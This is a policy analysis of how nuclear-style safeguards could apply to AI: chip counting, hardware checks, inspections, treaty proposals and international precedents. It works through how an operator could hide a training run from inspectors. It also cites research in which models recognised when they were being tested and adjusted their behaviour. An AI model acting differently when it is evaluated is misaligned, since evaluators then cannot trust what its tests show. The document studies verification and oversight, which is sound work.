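| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Lists of data centres, chips and large training runs | Well for large sites, which are hard to hide |
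| Measured inventory | A count of chips by serial number | Very well, because chips are separate objects |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on server racks and network connections, cameras in the halls | They show that nobody has moved the chips, but not what the chips computed |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres and laboratories | Possible now, but inspectors need to see records as well as machines |
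| Environmental samples | Measurements of power use and heat | Poorly, because computing leaves no residue |
| Additional Protocol | Short-notice visits to undeclared sites, and records from chip factories | Well for hidden chips, but staff can delete files before inspectors arrive |
| Yearly evaluation | A comparison of declarations, inspections and public information | Well, but a year is too long to wait |

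Power use is the closest equivalent to an environmental sample, but a weak one. A power meter can show that a building is using a lot of electricity today. If the operator finished a forbidden training run last month and deleted the records, the chips may hold no trace of it. An operator could delete the records within a 24-hour notice period, which is too short to clean up an enrichment plant.

Krawec examines 24 IAEA tools and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in the control of compute. She applies four tests:

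1. Technical feasibility: how complex would the tool be to build?
2. Institutional feasibility: could one party introduce it alone, or would several states have to cooperate?
3. Political feasibility: who would be willing and able to introduce it?
4. Temporal feasibility: could it start within about a year, or would it take many years?

She discusses three of the tools in detail. She rates a database of public information highly. The IAEA has one that automatically collects news, papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's public data on models and data centres already covers part of what it would need.

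Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, or send it more often. AI developers do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests that developers voluntarily report incidents, test results and participation in outside audits. She expects some to agree in the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

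A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one. The inventories would be confidential, like the declarations states make to the IAEA.

These ratings describe how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easiest tools would reveal the least. A public database contains only what developers and journalists have already published, so it would probably miss a secret training run. Inspectors would learn much more from an inventory, which is technically simple. Its rating is low because there is no authority, but governments could create one.

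### Are chips like uranium?

Inspectors can count or measure both chips and uranium, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Chips are even easier to account for than uranium in a processing plant, because they don't stick to pipes and each can have its own number. If a site starts with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and sends out 200, it should have exactly 10,300 left. Inspectors can also count whole fuel assemblies at a nuclear reactor. But border detectors that find uranium by its radiation can't detect smuggled chips.

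In an important way, though, a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because both are equipment for making the thing that worries people. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can measure the uranium that goes in and comes out, but the product of a training run is a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, someone could send it abroad in less than half an hour.

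Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall that inspectors can measure, but an account of model weights would balance even after a theft, because copying leaves the original in place. The size of the file gives a security team some chance of noticing the copying as it happens, as Ansari points out, but an inspector who arrives later has little to measure.

An AI agency would also have to keep lowering its compute threshold as training methods improve, whereas the 8 kg figure for plutonium depends on physics. Lowering the threshold would give the agency more and smaller sites to watch.

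### A hidden training run

Suppose a company declares a cluster of 200,000 H100 chips, the size of Colossus, and says that it only runs finished models for customers. It then secretly uses 1% of the chips to train a new model for 100 days. At the utilisation assumed earlier, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so the hidden run uses

2,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

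This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model. Yet the training run would break few existing rules. It is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and far below California's 10²⁶, and crossing those thresholds brings extra duties rather than a ban. If the cluster were in Malaysia and the secret user were a Chinese company, the supplier of the chips might need an American licence, because 2,000 H100s are well above the limit for remote access. After about two weeks, the run would also violate the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

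If a company with 200,000 chips in a building changed what some of them do, a chip count would not reveal it. All the chips would still be there, with the right serial numbers and intact seals. It would be as if a plant could make bomb material without moving any uranium.

If the company moved the 2,000 chips to a secret site, a count would help only if it came soon enough. Under the proposed agreement, states would update their chip registers at least every 90 days. If the company moved the chips just after an update, the run could be 90% complete by the next one. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of bomb-ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but even that would be too slow here.

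Inspectors could instead try to account for how the company used the chips:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − declared work − idle time and repairs

Over 100 days, the hidden run uses 4.8 million of the cluster's 480 million available chip-hours, or 1%. If 4% of the cluster is actually idle or broken, the company can report 5% and the account balances. The inspectors have the same problem as at the large plutonium plant, where the missing amount is smaller than the uncertainty. Power readings might not reveal the run either, because it would add only about 1% to the site's consumption, and customers' demand changes by more than that from hour to hour.

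To find the training run, inspectors need to compare several records. They could ask which customer each group of chips was serving and check the answer against bills, network traffic and the list of submitted jobs. Training normally requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so 2,000 chips that constantly exchange data with each other without sending any to a customer would look suspicious. The IAEA makes this kind of cross-check in its yearly evaluation, but AI inspectors would have to do it every week.

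### Testing what a model can do

Even if inspectors find the hidden model, they still have to work out how dangerous it is. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, regards this as the main obstacle to copying the IAEA. Rost argues that inspectors would have to be as capable as the model to check its abilities, whereas they can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being as capable as the people who run the plant. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy when they were being tested, and says that they adjust their behaviour.

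The Acheson-Lilienthal Report raised a similar worry about nuclear inspectors. The IAEA largely avoided the problem by measuring nuclear material, but measuring a model's weights doesn't show what the model can do.

Rost's argument is weaker for some abilities, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An inspector who couldn't break into a computer network can still see whether a model has broken into a simulated one. For a few severe dangers of this kind, a positive result is good evidence even if the tester is much less skilled than the model.

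A test that finds nothing dangerous is much weaker evidence than one that does. The tester may have used poor instructions or the wrong software tools, and the developer's own engineers would usually know better ones. Tests can also easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of never showing it. An agency could use tests to justify restricting a model, but it could not certify a model as harmless with the confidence the IAEA has when it weighs plutonium.

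### Three proposals compared

Chip counts and tests leave much of what developers do unverified, so researchers have suggested other checks. Hardware checks would have chips or data centres record their own activity. An agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would limit both training and research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would put foreign auditors inside AI companies.

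| | Hardware checks | MIRI's agreement | Whole-Lab Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could detect | Where chips are, how much they compute and, later, whether a training record is true | Large undeclared clusters, training above the limits and some forbidden research | The purpose of training runs and research at known companies |
| What they could miss | Older chips, copied weights and a model's abilities | Small hidden clusters, private research and dangerous uses of existing models | Secret laboratories, falsified records and copied weights |
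| Readiness | Some monitoring now, but treaty-grade devices in six to eight years or more | Inspections possible now, with less intrusive technology years away | Possible now if governments and companies give access |
| Exposure of secrets | Low, if the devices work as intended | High for training code and data | Very high, including messages, code and experiments |

### Checks built into hardware

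Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing limits, and sorts them into four groups by readiness: usable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records, power readings and physical inspections. Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time, though nobody was trying to fool it. At that accuracy, it would mislabel 500 jobs a week at a data centre that runs 10,000.

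Checking a chip's location should be possible fairly soon. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Location checks could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to Shanghai, but they would not detect the hidden run in the example, because those chips never move.

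A meter on the chip that counts operations would come closer. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. A treaty would need a meter that the owner can't secretly alter.

Proof of training would go further. During training, the chips would regularly save the weights, or a short code calculated from them, along with a record of the data used. An inspector could later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to check that the results match. If the records were reliable, a small sample would be enough to expose the hidden run. If 1% of the chips were used for it, an inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However, no current version is both provably secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

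Ansari finds that, apart from physical inspection, the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip devices, which would take another four years to spread widely enough. Chips sold in the meantime would lack them. This delay matters because governments can require such devices only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage could weaken by about 2032.

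The devices would not have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive and would leave traces. Ansari therefore compares a suitable standard to the IAEA's seals, which anyone can cut but which show evidence of it. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Inspectors would have to examine samples from the factory as well as from the data centre.

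World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* recommends that companies plan for inspections when they design a nuclear plant, which makes the inspections easier. Chip designers could do the same, for example by building in a meter that measures compute. A good meter would reveal very little about a developer's methods, because it could report the total compute without showing the code or the weights. But it would also reveal very little about what the compute was used for. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so a developer could add a dangerous ability without the meter showing anything unusual.

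Some designs would let an outside authority slow down or switch off a chip, as well as take measurements from it. IAEA inspectors have no such power over reactors, and many governments would hesitate to build an economy on chips that foreigners could disable. An agency that only needs to check compliance should leave this function out, because it would make the rest of the design much harder for governments to accept.

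### MIRI's limits on training and research

Scher and colleagues want an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prevent superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe. They expect this might take decades. The agreement sets the following limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, on-site inspectors and only permitted methods |
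| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities that accept monitoring |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, used about three times the maximum, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones above the maximum.

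The verification closely resembles nuclear safeguards. Within 120 days, states would declare every cluster above the limit and list its chips. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Monitors at chip factories would track new chips until they were installed. These rules would make it much harder for our company to move 2,000 chips to a secret site.

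Inside the declared data centres, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated runs of declared work. If a facility says it only answers customers' questions, inspectors could also have it replace the fast connections between chips with slower ones. This would be a simple way to prevent hidden large-scale training runs by current methods while leaving the chips useful, and inspectors wouldn't need to read any code.

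Inspections would require many staff. The US nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Keeping two inspectors at each of 50 data centres would take 36,500 inspector-days a year, more than two and a half times the number IAEA inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2023. Because the agreement covers clusters of as few as 17 chips, there could be thousands of sites at first, so it would let officials make states move their chips into fewer buildings.

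Finding the smaller clusters would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips or more, are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. A developer could split the 2,000 chips in the example among 125 sites of 16 chips each, for about $62 million at 2025 prices. Each site would look legal on its own, although linking them for one training run would be illegal. Groups of developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, as Ansari notes, though these models are far from the frontier.

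This is partly why the agreement includes its most controversial element, a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would also cover training methods that work across many small sites, and better AI chips. Without the ban, the limits would soon fail. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after three years a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start, and inspectors would have to watch desktop computers.

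Research is much harder to inspect than chips. A new training method may begin as a few lines of code tested on one machine. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Under their plan, inspectors would interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful research. Offering people good jobs is sensible, but it can't show that none of them is working on a forbidden idea in private. Inspectors are more likely to catch an organised programme, which needs many people and eventually a large test.

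A developer that wants to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to show officials all its training code and data. The agreement forbids inspectors from removing storage devices and requires a log of who has seen what. These rules protect data better than ideas, because an inspector who understands a new method can remember it. For military sites, the agreement allows more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This makes the agreement easier for governments to accept, but also gives them an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

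The agreement also covers the use of existing models in much less detail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. They wrote in 2025 that models didn't yet seem able to advance AI research substantially on their own. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, which makes the gap in the agreement's coverage of existing models larger than it was in 2025.

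### Auditors inside the companies

Whole-Lab Inspection accepts that privacy-preserving hardware isn't ready, but argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for it. It proposes that inspectors from the United States and China work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through the data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. AI models could help them search the records.

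This would address the question that chip counts leave open. In the example, an auditor could see that 2,000 chips had run for weeks without serving a customer, look up who submitted the job and ask that person what it was for. AI Frontiers suggests that auditors start with the jobs that use the most compute. They could also limit how long AI agents work on research without supervision, or compare a model's abilities before and after a new stage of training. A regulator that sees only total FLOP can't enforce rules like these.

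Access doesn't guarantee that auditors will understand what they see. OpenAI could read all its own records and still needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack. Employees who wanted to hide a project could also describe it as something harmless or discuss it outside the company's systems. But a large training run involves many people and leaves many records, and a company would have to keep all of them consistent while auditors asked questions.

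Auditors would also have to know about a laboratory before they could enter it. AI Frontiers proposes to find hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, and then checking satellite images and electricity use. It says this would let the two countries count chips with confidence. That may be true of future production, but it seems too optimistic about chips that companies have already sold. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by enough chips for more than 600 hidden runs like the one in the example.

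The greatest drawback is the loss of secrets. AI Frontiers argues that audits would change little, because employees already move between companies and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into computers. This is only partly convincing, because spies get some secrets, after some delay and at some risk, whereas an auditor with permission to read everything could learn a company's best methods in a few weeks. An auditor's access to the company's systems might also help someone steal the model weights.

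The article's comparison with arms control has the same weakness. American and Soviet inspectors could count each other's warheads without learning how to build them, but an auditor who reads training code sees the design itself. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the gate of a former missile factory could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but, as Scher and colleagues point out, they could not go inside the factory.

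Governments could reduce the exposure of confidential information by giving auditors only the access each rule requires. To check that a data centre doesn't train models, auditors need to see its network connections and job records, but not the developer's research notes. Enforcing a ban on certain kinds of research would require much more access. As on-chip meters and proof of training become reliable, auditors could give up some of their access to code and messages.

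All three proposals depend on knowing where the chips are. A chip register would cost little compared with the chips, and governments could start it with new sales and the largest data centres before they agree on any limit. The longer they wait, the more chips inspectors will have to trace through old invoices and resellers.

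## Can an international agency reach private companies?

One objection to modeling an AI agency on the IAEA is that it would miss the people who matter most. Private companies develop most frontier AI, but the IAEA's agreements bind only states.

Both premises are broadly right. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. They add that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how, and that companies have more reason than ever to look for loopholes. Hatz also attributes the objection to Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, gives another reason for doubt that would apply even if governments built every model: states act together against a danger only once they agree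 that it is credible and agree on what it is.

That conclusion doesn't follow, though, because a state that accepts an international duty can pass a law that makes companies carry it out. A treaty can also make a state responsible for what its companies do. Under general international law, a government isn't usually responsible for a private firm's actions unless it directed them, although it must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter. It requires a state to authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space and makes the state responsible for them, which gives the state a strong reason to license rocket launches carefully.

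Klyman and Piliero recommend the same rule for AI. If it had applied in June 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered Australia's Medicare portal, Australia could have held the US government responsible as well as the company. Their recommendation weakens the objection that an international agency can't reach private companies, since it would influence companies by putting a duty on states.

### From the treaty to the factory gate

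International inspectors usually reach a private company in four steps:

1. A treaty obliges the state to accept inspections and to pass the laws that they require.
2. National law obliges the operator to keep records, report to a national authority and admit inspectors.
3. The operator reports, and the national authority sends the information to the international agency.
4. Inspectors enter the site and compare what they find with the reports.

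The IAEA already reaches private nuclear companies through their governments. Bruce Power, a private Canadian company, runs eight reactors that it leases from a company owned by the province of Ontario. The safeguards agreement is between Canada and the IAEA, but Canadian regulations and Bruce Power's licence require the company to help Canada comply, so it must keep the records and let the inspectors in. If it refused, the Canadian regulator could take away its licence to run the reactors, so the IAEA needs no power of its own over the company.

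The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches much further into private industry, because many factories make or use chemicals that could also go into weapons. The convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reminded members that they must all adopt national laws to carry out the convention.

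Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 covers companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). They must give the government the information it asks for and let OPCW inspectors check it on site. Officials collect data from about 350 organisations each year and, within 90 days of the end of the year, declare to the OPCW what these organisations made and used.

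The OPCW inspected five British sites in 2025, three of them industrial, and analysed samples at one of the three. All five inspections ended with no unresolved issues. British organisations made 75 declarations that year in the categories from which the OPCW chooses industrial sites, so the chance of a visit was about one in 25. The chance was higher in 2024, when the OPCW carried out nine industrial inspections.

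The OPCW used to plan 241 industrial inspections a year. It cut the number during the pandemic and planned 200 for both 2024 and 2025. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain's ambassador, Rampling, supports restoring the number to 241. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) lists regular visits to industrial sites among the activities that help keep chemical weapons from terrorists.

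An AI agency would have far fewer companies to inspect. If it made 200 inspections a year and covered only the eleven leading developers, each would receive about 18. Even if those were spread across several data centres per company, each centre would be inspected far more often than a British chemical plant is.

Chemical companies also have trade secrets, and the convention protects them through managed access, which lets the host negotiate what inspectors see. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to showing whether a listed chemical is present. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show compliance another way. AI inspectors could work similarly, for instance with a test that shows only whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The method would work less well for auditing research.

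Private ownership does make inspection slower. In the United States, officials need a warrant if the owner of a chemical plant refuses a routine inspection. Companies can also lobby against inspections before any law requires them. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The convention still has no inspectors. Frontier AI developers are richer than most chemical companies, and their influence over their own governments is a more serious obstacle to inspection than their private ownership.

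### How the Khan network got round the system

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how private suppliers can escape this system. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, and took copies of its centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He led the country's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of engineers and traders. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, and a businessman in Dubai arranged the orders. In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian officials had a ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where they found crates of these parts.

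The IAEA had little chance of finding the factory. Pakistan had never signed the NPT, so it had no duty to accept full safeguards. Malaysia had signed, but the factory handled no uranium, and Malaysian law did not control the export of such parts. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Several of Khan's private suppliers lived in countries with stricter laws, and courts in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa later convicted some of them.

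The UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every UN member to prohibit private actors from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also protect dangerous materials and control their export. The resolution covers countries that never signed the NPT, including Pakistan, which voted for it as a Council member.

Resolution 1540 created no inspectors, however. A committee collects reports from governments and helps them find assistance, but it can't punish a state that does nothing. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law only in 2010. A duty on every state is a useful start, but governments may take years to turn it into laws that officials enforce.

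Traders who smuggle AI chips already use some of Khan's methods, such as false customers and deliveries through third countries. But they can't copy his Malaysian factory, because no ordinary workshop can make an H100. Belfield notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that coordinates nuclear exports. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. A smuggling network for AI would have to get its chips from one of these companies or their customers, which makes sales records much more useful than they were against Khan.

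A Security Council resolution similar to 1540 could require every state to license large AI data centres and keep records of who buys advanced chips. It would apply even to states that refused to join an AI agency. It would pass only if none of the Council's five permanent members vetoed it.

### Inspecting the regulator

An agency can also examine how well each government regulates its companies and leave inspecting the companies to national officials. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, does this for airlines. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each member state has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a proper procedure for licensing airlines.

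In 2015 ICAO published a warning about Thailand because the Thai regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new routes. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined the airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The penalties came from other governments rather than ICAO. Those governments used ICAO's findings to decide which airlines to let in, which gave Thai airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator.

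Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met international standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose production involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Belfield adds two more precedents for this approach: the International Maritime Organization, which deals with shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how countries fight money laundering.

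Certification needs few international inspectors, and a company shows its secrets only to its own government. But an auditor who examines a regulator learns about the companies mostly through that regulator. In aviation, accidents and inspections at foreign airports provide other evidence. AI has fewer such checks. A country may also have only one or two frontier developers, and a government that is proud of them or depends on them could pass excellent laws but enforce them leniently.

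Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency monitor companies and large computing clusters more directly, with support from a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This restriction copies the NPT's rule on nuclear exports. A state that later complied could buy chips again.

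Belfield's plan begins with a register of advanced chips, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each sale or transfer would go into the register. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every reseller would have a reason to check its customers. Inspectors would audit a random sample of chips. Hardware that confirms a chip's location or limits its use would come later, and members would refuse chips to states outside the agency only after that.

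| Model | Who is examined | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear sites, public and private | The Board can report the state to the Security Council |
| Civil aviation | The national regulator | Other states may restrict the country's airlines |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | The national regulator | Members restrict trade in AI products and inputs |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Companies and data centres, as well as compliance by the state | Members stop exporting advanced chips to the state |

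The chip agreement would make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by moving to a country with weak ones. Such a country, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven, would have difficulty getting chips. It couldn't rely on a stockpile for long either. If the largest training runs kept growing at their recent rate, a state with just enough compute for today's largest run and no new chips would, after two years, have only a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth of the compute needed for the largest run at that time.

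However, Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, partly because of antagonism between the two countries and fear of Chinese espionage. It would then not cover six of the eleven leading developers. China also makes some of its own chips and gets others through smuggling. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training across distant sites would weaken the case for all four of his institutions, and developers have made progress on both.

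He also expects inspections to come late. The IAEA didn't have a model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s, about 13 years after the agency was founded. An AI agency that took as long would begin inspecting around 2040, even if governments founded it next year.

### One training run in four countries

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, renting about 58,000 H100s for 100 days in a Malaysian data centre. A factory in Taiwan made the chips, and most of the model's customers are in Germany. The table shows what would happen under the rules of December 2026 and under an agency with IAEA-style powers in all four places.

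| Part of the run | Who must report now | Who may inspect now | With an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in California | The developer publishes a safety framework and reports critical incidents to the state | American investigators with legal authority; others by invitation | The developer declares the run in advance, and inspectors check its records and test the model |
| Data centre in Malaysia | The chip supplier must obtain an American licence for most shipments | Malaysian officials, and American export officers if Malaysia agrees | The operator declares its chips and records large jobs, and inspectors visit |
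| Chip factory in Taiwan | Exporters follow Taiwanese and American export rules | Taiwanese officials | The factory reports each chip's serial number and buyer, and inspectors check samples |
| Customers in Germany | The developer notifies the European Commission, because the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can demand documents and test the model | Ordinary customers report nothing; companies that substantially modify the model do |

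The Commission can't enter the Malaysian building, though it could currently learn a lot about the model. It hears about the model mainly because the company wants to sell it in Europe. If the company trained the model only for its own research, European officials might not hear about it unless something went wrong.

A treaty would have to say which state is responsible for each part, or each state might assume that another was checking. The simplest rule would make the data centre's host state report the chips and the developer's host state report the model. The agency could then compare the two reports. If the Californian developer declared a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the Malaysian records showed twice as many chip-hours as that run needed, inspectors could ask what the remaining chip-hours were used for.

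Involving several states makes the system less dependent on any one of them. If the United States stayed out, Malaysia could still require the data centre to record its customers' jobs and admit inspectors. The inspectors would see how many chips the developer used and for how long, but would not have access to its staff and research notes in California. If Malaysia stayed out, the United States could order the developer to hand over its copies of the records.

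Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, but IAEA inspectors work there under an older arrangement that also involves the United States. An AI agency would need a similar arrangement, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

Most frontier training involves fewer countries than this example, because American companies do much of theirs at home. When an American company trains a model in Virginia, the developer and the data centre are in the same country. If the United States refuses to take part, the agency can track the chips to the American border and test the model after its release, but it can't observe the training.

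### Britain's testers and the White House

A dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 showed how much outside evaluators depend on the host state. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests American models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

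Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official justified it to Politico partly by saying "they're American companies".

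The United States then changed its mind and let developers give Britain early access again, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed on 11 October (CNA, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

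It is unclear how much testing AISI missed. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, and British ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. Reuters describes a request to the companies, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a policy requiring White House approval. No published order settles which description is more accurate, but after the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June, a developer could hardly treat such a request as optional.

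OpenAI and Anthropic, both private companies, had let experts from the British government's AISI test their models for years. The obstacle in September was the US government, which is nearly the opposite of what the private-actor objection predicts. An OPCW inspector has a legal right to enter a British chemical plant, but AISI has no such right to test an American model. A British law could at most make testing a condition of selling the model in Britain. A treaty could give outside evaluators a right of access that the White House couldn't withdraw with a phone call, but only if the United States accepted it.

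### States that exempt themselves

Copying the IAEA too closely would leave this gap. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT exempts from safeguards, have signed only voluntary agreements. Each state offers the IAEA a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses a few to inspect. The state can keep military sites off the list and remove others later.

The eleven leading AI developers are in two of these five states, the United States and China. An agency with the same exemption could thoroughly inspect a developer in Canada or Brazil, but it would see only what the US and Chinese governments chose to show it of those eleven.

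The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. The United States and China are both full members with the same duties as every other member, and inspectors visit commercial factories in both countries. The United States has weakened its commitment somewhat, since American law lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. But American companies still have to make declarations and open their plants to inspectors.

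### Projects that a government hides

A government that wants to hide its own project has no reason to pass on the agency's questions. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the Assad government then concealed part of its weapons programme. The OPCW reports that by March 2026 its experts had resolved only 7 of 26 open issues with Syria's declarations. More than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, and the experts had visited 20 of them in the previous year.

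Syria's new government cooperates with inspectors, but that has not always been enough. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, which the OPCW had asked the Syrian authorities to keep in place, and found them gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base in December and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard, where the team found parts that may have come from them. Deleting an AI project's files to hide it would be much easier than removing the cylinders.

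The OPCW also can't investigate wherever it likes. Its Director-General says it has no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan and has not received a sufficiently substantiated request. Members of the convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. However, no state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

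*Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty on superintelligence, would make such an inspection harder to begin. The treaty's agency would have a council of 15 states, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council. A majority would have to approve each challenge inspection, and no state would have a veto. But a government that suspected a rival would have to persuade up to seven others, perhaps by revealing what its spies had found. The OPCW rule would suit an AI agency better because it lets an inspection begin quickly and puts the burden on those who want to stop it.

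### Published models and small developers

The legal chain works only if the state can identify the operator. Before a company publishes a model's weights, its host state can easily identify it and could require a test or a licence. After publication, anyone with a copy can be the operator, and an agency would have no site to visit.

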